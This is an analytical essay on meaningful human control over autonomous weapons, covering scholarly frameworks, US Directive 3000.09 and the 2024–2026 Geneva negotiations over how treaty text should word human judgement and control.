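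A narrower target profile helps with distinction but not with proportionality, which depends on who is near the target at that moment. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an enemy can quickly move a mobile radar next to a school or a hospital. The munition would identify the radar correctly and attack it anyway. Preventing disproportionate harm therefore depends almost entirely on an operator who supervises the attack by video feed and can call it off.

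The enemy may then jam the link. The army can prepare for this by programming the munition to abort when it loses contact, so that a limit on the weapon makes up for the lost supervision. A commander who instead lets it continue no longer has adequate control. The army could still limit the search to one courtyard and thirty seconds. Limits that tight might restore enough certainty, but only by removing the weapon's autonomy, since the commander would by then have more or less picked the target.

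SIPRI finds another limit when the targets are people, because a person can gain legal protection after the army has set the search area and loaded the target profile. It therefore concludes that weapons aimed at people probably always need close human supervision or direct human control of each attack. For weapons aimed at objects, it accepts that supervision may be unnecessary in some narrow cases, if the other two kinds of control make it certain enough that no protected person is at risk.

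Better technology changes some of this. In 2020 SIPRI thought that machines' weak grasp of context severely restricted where anyone could use them unsupervised, and machine perception has improved a great deal since. But SIPRI expected unpredictability to remain a problem whatever a system's technical abilities. In the town, for example, a commander with better recognition software still cannot know at launch where the radar will be ten minutes later, or who will be walking past it.

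### Sharkey's levels and a strict default

The three levers show how to adjust control but not where to start. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) offers a five-level scale for the supervision lever, adapted from research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey is a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopted Sharkey's scale with small changes and built a legal rule on it.

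| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for targets that people chose in planning, or for places without civilians |
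| 4 | Software selects and attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for purely defensive use against objects |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable | Excluded, unless limits on area and time are extremely tight |

Sharkey bases his verdicts on the psychology of judgement. People can reason quickly and automatically or more slowly and deliberately. Time pressure pushes them towards fast reasoning, in which they suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter without checking the surroundings, which would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Sharkey therefore wants the operator to know the situation in the target area, notice changes in it, take an active part in the attack, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

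Sharkey rejects level 3 because people tend to approve what a computer suggests. The engineer Mary Cummings tested an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles in flight and found that operators working at this level became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. At level 4 the attack goes ahead unless someone objects, which he thinks undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians.

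These are good reasons to want level 1 or 2 control for a weapon used over a town, but they are much weaker for a gun whose target is a missile with nobody inside. Sharkey's scale grades only one of the three means of control, the interaction between the operator and the software, so the same gun gets the same grade at sea and in a harbour.

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to account for the rest of the situation with "bridge rules", which are if-then statements. The "if" part describes what the mission is (defensive or offensive, against people or objects), where it takes place, and how the system works, including whether it learns, loiters or operates in a swarm. The "then" part gives the level of human control required. One rule might be that if a system only defends against objects, and its surroundings are orderly enough, then people must supervise it and be able to override it, which is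 level 4. This rule would cover the ship's gun but not the munition over the town. Because the munition is offensive and loiters among civilians, a person would have to choose its target.

Each rule must also let people catch the machine's errors, remain answerable for crimes, and make the decisions that affect human life. Because of the last two requirements, a low error rate alone would not justify an exception for a weapon.

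The most important part of the proposal is its default, which applies Levels 1 and 2 to every weapon and use that states have not expressly exempted. An unforeseen weapon would therefore start under strict control, and its owner could not relax that control without other states' agreement, even if the weapon performed well in tests. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) sets out a simpler rule that prohibits weapons with no person in or on the loop and allows some supervised ones under restrictive conditions.

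Amoroso and Tamburrini's version of variable control is stricter in places than the ICRC's fixed minimum, because it requires a person to choose the target unless states have agreed to an exemption. As they describe the ICRC's proposal as it stood in 2021, a weapon aimed at objects could select its own targets if a person supervised it and could veto its attacks. They are wary even of the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside an area its operator has marked out. They count it as full human control if the operator orders a salvo against one particular line of tanks, but not if the missile searches the area for itself. The missile's autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

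### Reasons and responsibility

A level of supervision describes what a person does, but not why that amounts to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain this using a theory from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions from a single mind to a system of people and machines.

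Their first condition for meaningful human control, which they call tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it would behave if circumstances were different. For example, if children were at the target, the system would have to detect them, and if their presence gave the commander a reason to stop, the attack would have to stop.

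A system can give correct results and still fail this test. The paper describes an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracking helps to explain why the situation matters so much. The commander launches the munition to destroy an enemy radar without excessive harm to civilians, but the munition responds only to radar signals. Over empty sea, civilians are rarely near the target, so a crude sensor may track the commander's reasons well enough. Over a town, anyone walking past the radar gives the commander a reason against striking that the munition cannot detect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about driverless cars. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if engineers change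 its environment by giving it a separate lane.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think its use is the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Nobody is in control in this case, even though everyone has followed procedure, because no one person meets both requirements.

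Requiring users to understand an autonomous weapon system and its likely effects in context is demanding, and drafts of the treaty text have not clearly included this requirement. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* criticised the draft for lacking a clear one.

The theory does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them, so two governments could accept it and disagree about every actual weapon. Control in this sense also does not make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon because it suits the plan may satisfy both conditions and would still plainly be guilty of a crime. The theory is good at exposing cases where a person is present and presses the button but the system does not respond to anything that person cares about.

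### Control across the targeting process

If tracing can lead back to a designer or a planner, most of the control may occur outside the moment of attack. In a 2019 article, *Moving beyond semantics on autonomous weapons*, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued for studying how militaries exercise control in actual operations. SIPRI draws on this work when it describes control as spread over the many people and steps in a targeting cycle. Before a munition flies over the town, staff may have set the aim of the campaign, analysts may have studied the radar, and a lawyer may have reviewed the plan. A commander then chooses the weapon and the hour. Each of these decisions narrows what the munition can do. Afterwards, others assess the damage.

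Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, similarly objects that the idea of a "fully autonomous" weapon ignores military planning and decision-making. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* raises the question of control by designers and by the campaign planner who allowed the weapon into the area. These are useful corrections because people in the debate often picture a machine acting alone.

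Mark Roorda went further, arguing that if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, a weapon can remain under sufficient control with nobody involved at the moment of attack. In his view, commanders who use a weapon outside the conditions it suits are clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require someone close to the attack in time or space. But they doubt that present procedures are enough, because a general with an official duty to assess the weapon may still be unable to judge, among other things, whether it can follow the law in the place where it is used, how well it resists hacking and how well its operators are trained.

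SIPRI adds that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace measures that let users judge the specific attack. This seems right for the town, where the lawyer, the analysts and the commander could all do their work perfectly and still not know about a bus that stops beside the radar. Planning can make such surprises rarer, and in open sea it may make them rare enough for planning to suffice. Spreading control over more people also creates a risk that each of them will feel the decision was somebody else's.

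### Whether "context-appropriate" can excuse anything

One objection is that a government could call any level of control appropriate. If an army left a munition circling a town for six hours, it could say that jamming made supervision impossible and that the commander's decision at launch was all the control the context allowed. The phrase "context-appropriate", which was still in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) as of December 2025, provides no way to show that this claim is wrong. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair was asking delegations in 2025 which contextual factors should determine the amount and timing of control.

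Supporters reply that the phrase was meant to accompany specific duties. Under the July 2024 draft, which Article 36 reproduces, states "must" limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of an operation, and the number of engagements. They also had to prevent a system from changing its own mission without appropriate control and human judgement. The draft counted a weapon that needs only "nominal human input" as autonomous, so that a government could not avoid the rules by having someone approve each attack without scrutiny. Duties like these would require a state to limit a weapon, though it could still argue about how much.

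States disagree about whether the measures should be mandatory. In the United Nations debate of September 2026, Ireland insisted that they stay mandatory, warning that the text would otherwise only restate existing law. Switzerland said the text should not make judgement, control or concrete measures appear optional. South Korea and Türkiye regarded the measures as examples. The United States preferred a longer list from which each state could choose, and doubted that rules on changing a weapon's parameters or deactivating it would always be necessary.

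Supporters of variable control cannot easily reject the American point, because it follows from their own reasoning. If tight limits on a weapon can make up for weak supervision, then a missile that searches a patch of empty sea for twenty seconds may not need an off switch. Making every measure compulsory would remove the flexibility that made the view attractive. The best solution is probably to require certain kinds of limit, such as those on target, area and time, and let their values vary. However, a limit as loose as thirty days would still satisfy a requirement to set a time limit.

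Amoroso and Tamburrini's default deals with this better, because the army with the munition over the town would have to point to an exemption that other states had accepted, rather than simply describe its own conduct as appropriate. It would be difficult to get states to adopt such a rule and then agree on exemptions without stretching words like "defensive". Amoroso and Tamburrini see the risk in letting a government write its own exceptions. They praise the US Department of Defense's directive for setting different levels of control for different uses, but note that it also allows senior officials to override those levels.

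## The view that only lawful results matter, so control may fall as weapons improve

The American directive that Amoroso and Tamburrini partly admire reflects a view that goes further than theirs. On this view, human control is one means of obeying the law, along with accurate sensors, good intelligence and trained crews. The law exists to protect civilians and others outside the fight, so if a weapon protects them better with less human involvement, commanders should involve people less.

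The United States and Israel hold a version of this view as policy. Russia, India and Türkiye resist an international standard of control, mostly for their own reasons. Several scholars also argue that the need for control will shrink as the technology improves.

### Judgement instead of control

In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), American diplomats prefer the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control" because people shape a weapon throughout its development and use, not only when someone decides to engage a target.

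The fullest account of "appropriate levels" is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks. Its central aim is for force to do what commanders and operators intend. An engagement is "unintended" if it harms people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, or causes more collateral damage than the law, their orders or their intentions allow. Even a strike on an authorised target can be unintended if, for example, the two sides agree a ceasefire before the weapon arrives.

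The United States also rejects a single level of judgement for every case. The Phalanx and the Patriot air-defence system hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be more appropriate for them. The United States expected such cases to become more common as engineers improved autonomous functions, which is the clearest official statement that control may fall as weapons improve.

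The paper adds that a machine can serve a person's intentions by taking control away. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. This is a good example but an easy case, because every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground. In an attack on a radar, a commander may have formed no intention about a bus that stops beside it until somebody sees the bus.

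Israel has taken a similar position in Geneva. It prefers the term "judgement" to "control", says that human judgement will always be part of the process, and holds that the form of that judgement must depend on the weapon and the circumstances. Like the United States, it has argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon first issued its policy in 2012, and the current version is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for "appropriate levels" of judgement but does not define them. It also requires realistic testing against an adaptive enemy, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and weapons that finish an engagement within the intended time and area. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop or request more operator input.

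The Directive relies mainly on a review by senior officials. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Before the armed forces field it, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. In the first round the officials check the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. In the second they check that tests have shown the weapon performs as designed, that training is adequate and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. The weapon must go through both rounds again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

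Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. One is a supervised gun that defends a ship or base against sudden or massed attacks and engages only objects, such as the Phalanx in that role. Another is a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but all tanks of one model do not. A new radar-hunting munition like the Harpy would need approval.

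That line can be hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected. The answer determines whether the weapon should have had a senior review.

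The Directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require an operator to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revision did not add it. Yet in June 2026 a defence official described a stricter rule than the written one, telling reporters, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

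### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days and to review it every year, so that it keeps pace with AI. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

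A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite, especially one that shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch had already warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate judgement. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, but he also said Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

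The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write both the judgement standard and the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

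Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. It aims to have the command working by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The armed forces may therefore reorganise around these weapons before anyone outside the government knows what the new rules require.

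### Russia, India and Türkiye

Russia accepts in its Geneva papers that people should keep control of autonomous weapons, but it says each state should choose the forms and methods, and it considers existing law sufficient. In 2023, a Russian diplomat told a UN debate that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At a UN meeting on military AI in June 2026, Russia's representative opposed all binding measures, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

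India's objections concern timing, forum and fairness more than the merits of the weapons. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 because it wanted the subject to stay in the CCW, and it has called a binding treaty premature. It has also warned against new rules that would widen the technological gap between states. A country still developing these weapons has reason to fear a standard that only the most advanced armies can meet.

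On the last day of the Geneva talks in September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and judgement create no standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a UN transcript. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and the delegate insisted that the word "must" in the text binds each state only to its existing obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus on that understanding and repeated that the work should not lead to a treaty.

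None of these three positions depends on machines being better than people. A government could require an operator to approve every shot and still refuse to let other governments impose that rule. The five states do not vote as a bloc. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States, Russia and Israel were among five countries that opposed a General Assembly committee's resolution on military AI in November 2025, while 166 supported it. India and Türkiye did not oppose it. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but now said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

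### The argument from progress

Arkin, the roboticist who argued that a robot could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, began with how badly people behave in war. He often cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he argued that a robot would feel no anger or desire for revenge, could combine more sensors than a person can, and would be less prone to interpret new information to fit existing beliefs. He argued that it could also report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

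Arkin's proposed design includes an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack unless its programmed rules both require and permit force. He expected such robots to work alongside soldiers on narrow tasks, such as clearing buildings, but did not think the robots of the time were good enough. He has supported a moratorium until they are, so his position only partly supports governments that want to field the weapons now.

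The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. Designers first automate steering, then tracking, then the timing of a shot, because engagements are speeding up or links to operators are unreliable. There is no obvious point at which a permitted weapon becomes a forbidden one, so anyone writing a rule early would have to guess where to draw the line, and might outlaw a later system that spares civilians. Anderson and Waxman wanted states to develop standards gradually, starting with their own weapons reviews. The United States also argued for this in 2018, warning that new international standards could become obsolete soon after states agreed on them. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS in 2026 that a policy on military AI could be out of date in six months.

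This argument is strong against rules that name a technique or an error rate, but weak against a rule such as "a person must be able to stop the attack", which can apply to a weapon of any quality. It also shows that the line is hard to draw, but not that a line is unnecessary.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then at the US Naval War College, argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that existing law can adequately regulate autonomous weapons. They distinguished a weapon that is unlawful in itself from an unlawful use of a lawful weapon. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still be lawful against tanks in an empty desert or warships far from other shipping, but a commander who sends it into a town violates existing law.

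The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) mainly cites past weapons as evidence that autonomy helps civilians. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years with hundreds of bombs before a handful of laser-guided ones destroyed it. More accurate weapons need fewer shots and smaller warheads. Robots that scout ahead also let soldiers wait before firing, because nobody's life is in immediate danger. Most of these examples show the value of precision or of keeping soldiers at a distance, while a person still picks the target. The Sensor-Fuzed Weapon is a closer precedent because it releases submunitions that detect and attack individual armoured vehicles instead of scattering explosives over an area.

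### When the law might require autonomy

If machines come to spare more civilians, the duty to take all feasible precautions might require commanders to involve people less, though holders of this view rarely draw that conclusion. Suppose an army must use a munition with two settings to destroy a rocket launcher in a town. In the first setting, an operator approves the target, which takes twenty seconds, and the munition often has to circle back over a street that is filling with people. In the second, it strikes as soon as it recognises the launcher. If both settings are equally likely to destroy the launcher, and the commander expects, based on good tests in similar streets, two civilian deaths with approval and one without, the duty of precaution favours leaving the operator out.

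The United States came close to this conclusion when it wrote that using a technology that advances the protection of civilians is likely to be "more ethical than refraining". This was a claim about ethics, not a legal duty. Armies have generally denied that owning guided bombs obliges them to use them every time, because what is "feasible" depends on cost, stocks and other needs of the campaign. A duty to use autonomy would face the same resistance, probably from some of the governments that now praise its humanitarian benefits.

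The commander would also have to consider a third setting, in which the munition selects the launcher by itself while an operator watches and can cancel the attack. An operator who can only cancel an attack usually cannot add to the harm it does, so this setting will often be better than the other two. It fails when people die because the weapon waits for the operator, as in missile defence, or when the operator cancels an attack by mistake and the launcher fires on another town. The duty of precaution therefore gives a strong reason in some cases to stop requiring approval for each attack, but a much weaker reason to remove the operator's ability to cancel one.

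The duty also does not make a treaty banning some of these weapons unlawful, because it applies only to the choice among weapons the attacker may lawfully use. States banned blinding lasers even though a soldier blinded by one might otherwise have been killed. They could likewise ban a weapon that would sometimes save civilians, though they ought to admit that some civilians would die as a result.

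### Whether a machine's result can be lawful without human judgement

The view depends on telling lawful results from unlawful ones, which is difficult because the proportionality rule judges an attack by the harm the attacker expects rather than the harm that follows. A commander who shells a market on a weak rumour breaks the law even if the stalls turn out to be empty. An attack on an ammunition depot may be lawful even if it kills ten people who nobody could have known were inside. Casualty counts are therefore good evidence about a weapon, but they do not show whether its attacks were lawful.

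The rule also requires comparing lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. Software can estimate how many people a blast will kill, but somebody still has to decide how many deaths destroying a radar is worth. The answer may change within hours, because the radar may matter greatly before an air raid and hardly at all once the aircraft are home.

CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the US Navy, proposed that the Geneva talks focus on an outcome, reducing inadvertent engagements, instead of on processes such as human control. This outcome is easier to measure than lawfulness but doesn't cover all of it, because a weapon that did exactly what a reckless commander intended would still do well on this measure.

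The American answer is that the machine need not make legal assessments, because people can make them beforehand and restrict the weapon accordingly. If an enemy headquarters complex is a military objective, a commander can confine an autonomous weapon to that complex, much as artillery officers restrict their fire to an area. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) extends the permitted uses to targets the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that people could set in advance how much civilian harm would be acceptable for each kind of target, choosing cautious values. The machine would then estimate the harm and not attack if the estimate exceeded the limit.

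These are good replies, but they still leave the judgement to a person. If the weapon works only with values that people have set, control during the attack may fall a long way, but human judgement remains essential beforehand. Better sensors would improve the estimate of harm but would not update the value assigned to the radar. Someone must keep that value current, which requires contact with the weapon, or the mission must be short enough for the value to hold. The view therefore supports dropping the requirement that a person approve every shot much more strongly than it supports doing without people.

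### Who decides that a weapon is good enough

Under the Directive, the department that wants the weapon also decides whether it is ready. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the Directive contains no figures. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, not as reducing risk as far as possible. Any weapon policy has to accept some risk, since an army that never fires also fails. But deciding what is "acceptable" means judging whose lives to risk and for what, which engineers cannot determine from test results. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

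Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make these reviews transparent and limit waivers. It also noted that the Directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes. A defender of the American system could answer that states review all their weapons themselves, and that no international body certifies bombs or submarines. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* adds that US policy already contains the rules and constraints the General Assembly has called for. Anderson and Waxman saw that such a system needs trust, and urged the United States to resist its habit of secrecy about military technology.

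The comparison with bombs is imperfect because a good test result for an autonomous weapon would reduce what people have to do, whereas nobody proposes that a more accurate bomb should free its owner from a duty to supervise it. The army that produces the test result would therefore also benefit from it. A rival government that cannot see the evidence may assume the worst and loosen its own rules.

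The Senate committee's draft would help somewhat. According to the Arms Control Association, it would create a repository of failures and near misses and make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in the same year's budget request.

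## Whether a person must be able to intervene after launch

Supporters of all three views want a person to decide whether to launch an autonomous weapon, but they disagree about whether anyone must be able to stop it afterwards. Those who favor a fixed minimum of human control want someone to be able to intervene wherever that is feasible. Those who would let control vary would sometimes accept tight limits on the weapon's area and time of operation instead. Those who care only about lawful results see no need for a separate rule. Governments argued about this in Geneva, in a dispute over a few lines of text on human control.

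### From a prohibition to a list of measures

The delegates worked from a "rolling text" that the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised during the talks (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). Digital Watch summarises the version of 8 November 2024 as prohibiting the use of these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Under such a rule, an attack without adequate control would be unlawful even if it destroyed only a lawful target.

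By the revision of 12 May 2025, the phrase had a smaller role. At a consultation that month, the advocacy group Article 36 described it as shorthand, according to Reaching Critical Will. The group said the draft gave the phrase content through more specific rules rather than imposing it as a blanket obligation. The chair was also asking delegations whether control over the weapon itself was necessary, a question he had first asked in March (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

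The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. It said states "should" ensure this through several measures, including the limits on targets, time, area and engagements that the July 2024 draft had made mandatory. States would also ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms.

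Because of the "and/or", a state could satisfy this clause with either a radio link that lets an operator call the weapon off or a timer that destroys the weapon when its search ends. The link lets a person act on new information, while the timer only ends the mission at a moment somebody chose before launch. So the December draft did not clearly require that anyone be able to intervene. A different clause prohibited using a weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. For a long flight over inhabited land, that clause might have required more than the deactivation clause.

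The UN's disarmament office lists another rolling text from 5 June 2026 and a draft final report from 7 July (UNODA, 2026). In the July wording that delegates read out in September, the main sentence no longer contained "context-appropriate". That sentence made human judgement and control necessary for complying with the law, and the draft listed the operational context separately, among the factors to consider. The draft also added a clarification, missing from the December text, that human judgement and control need not mean constant direct control. The ICRC urged states to keep the July draft's detailed measures, which it regarded as the practical guidance on how to meet the requirement.

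### Why the order of the words mattered

On 1 September the chair showed delegates a new version that called for "control and human judgement". It said that people exercise this control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon will comply with IHL. The United Nations has published an automatic transcript of that afternoon's debate.

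The word "human" applies to both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only to "judgement" in the new order, so "control" could mean anything that keeps a weapon within bounds, including the weapon's own software. Pakistan objected on this ground. It said that people set the search area, the time limit and the target profile, and that a text mentioning only "control" invites the reading that a machine could control itself. Belgium did not want control to become a technical function detached from human judgement. It recalled that even the old phrase was a compromise for the many delegations that had first asked for "meaningful human control".

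Some delegations also cared whether "judgement" or "control" came first. Pakistan and Japan both cited a statement by the African group that judgement precedes control. On this view, a person first works out what the law requires and then controls the weapon so that it complies. Pakistan had explained the two terms this way a year earlier, according to the South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21 in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026).

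Israel supported the new order for much the same reason that Pakistan opposed it. It argued that joining the two words into one concept encourages people to read the text as requiring continuing human control over the weapon's operation. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that keep an attack lawful, and that it is the judgement that must remain human. Another control might be a digital boundary that makes a munition turn back. A person draws the boundary, but software enforces it, and it still works when an enemy jams the radio.

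The British are right about how weapons work, but their point doesn't require the new word order. The July draft already counted limits on area and time as ways of exercising human control, because people choose those limits. The trouble came from moving the adjective. If the phrase had been "human control and judgement", the order of the nouns would hardly have mattered.

Norway, Belgium and Bulgaria disliked the change but would accept it if the next sentence made clear that people exercise the control. Norway and Belgium also wanted that sentence strengthened, so the debate turned to what those people must be able to do.

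### The September exchange

Ireland proposed that, however people exercise control, they must make the necessary judgement and remain able to act on it throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when no person could think fast enough to intervene meaningfully.

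Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack, and asked Ireland to drop the words "throughout the operation of the system". It also pointed out that an autonomous weapon's onboard software can abort an attack later than a person could. This is an advantage, but only when the reason to abort is something the weapon can detect, and a munition that homes in on radar signals, for example, cannot detect a bus.

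Norway denied that the Irish wording required constant control. Norway said someone must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law calls for one. To make this explicit, it proposed wording under which people must keep this capacity "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

Israel objected even to the chair's milder sentence, because a reader might take it to require a human determination for every use. It wanted the paragraph to say that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided the use complies with IHL. In Israel's view, the text should state the legal outcome and let each state choose the process.

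Pakistan had the opposite worry about the same sentence. It feared that a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith, before launch, that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander who plans an attack thoroughly but launches a munition with no radio receiver has taken care and has no capacity to restrain the munition after launch.

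The ICRC took a middle position on what existing law requires. It agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but it said people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It also considered all the draft's measures compulsory, including the one on deactivation, even if their details vary. It noted that the draft required only that the user be able to deactivate the weapon, not that the user do so. Sri Lanka was stricter, and called indirect control a loophole that would let machines attack without anyone supervising them in real time.

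The United States accepted part of Ireland's concern, that a long time may pass between a person's judgement and the weapon's effects. It suggested a new measure under which people would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene, "to the extent feasible" and as the rules on attack require. This position was closer to Norway's than to Israel's, and differed from Norway's mainly in the word "feasible".

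### The argument from constant care

Norway based its position on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Because the care must be constant, the duty continues after launch. If circumstances change so that an attack would now be unlawful, the people responsible must reconsider it, which has little point if nobody can alter the attack.

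The words "constant care" seem meant to stop an army from escaping the duty to cancel an unlawful attack by choosing not to look. An army could otherwise argue that the duty arises only when it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful, and that it broke no rule because nobody was watching. The words do not settle how hard an army must look or for how long.

A better objection is that gunners cannot recall a shell, yet nobody thinks artillery is unlawful for that reason. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so the gunners' knowledge of the target is still current. Long-range missiles are a harder case for Norway. At 250 metres a second, a cruise missile takes 40 minutes to reach a building 600 kilometres away. If its crew cannot redirect it, the strike is based on a judgement made 40 minutes earlier. States still have not treated such missiles as unlawful in themselves.

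The person who launches the cruise missile knows where it will strike. Planners can study who uses the building, choose an hour when it is usually empty, and keep a camera on it until launch. The user of a searching munition has to make a similar prediction about every place in the search area where a target might appear. The duty of constant care therefore supports a requirement that becomes stricter the longer a judgement must hold and the larger the area it must cover. That falls short of a rule that every autonomous weapon needs a recall link, and Norway did not ask for such a rule.

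The argument also has limited reach as treaty law, because Türkiye, the United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol. Article 57 binds them only to the extent that it is also customary law.

### A missile 30 seconds away

Suppose a ship's radar first sees an incoming missile at 18 kilometres, and the missile flies at 600 metres a second. It will arrive in 18,000 ÷ 600 = 30 seconds. Assume, for illustration, that the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a reliable track and that the ship must open fire 10 seconds before impact. That leaves 15 seconds for someone to read the display, decide and press a button. If four missiles arrive together, the same person has less than 4 seconds for each. A missile flying twice as fast would arrive in 15 seconds, leaving the crew no time to decide.

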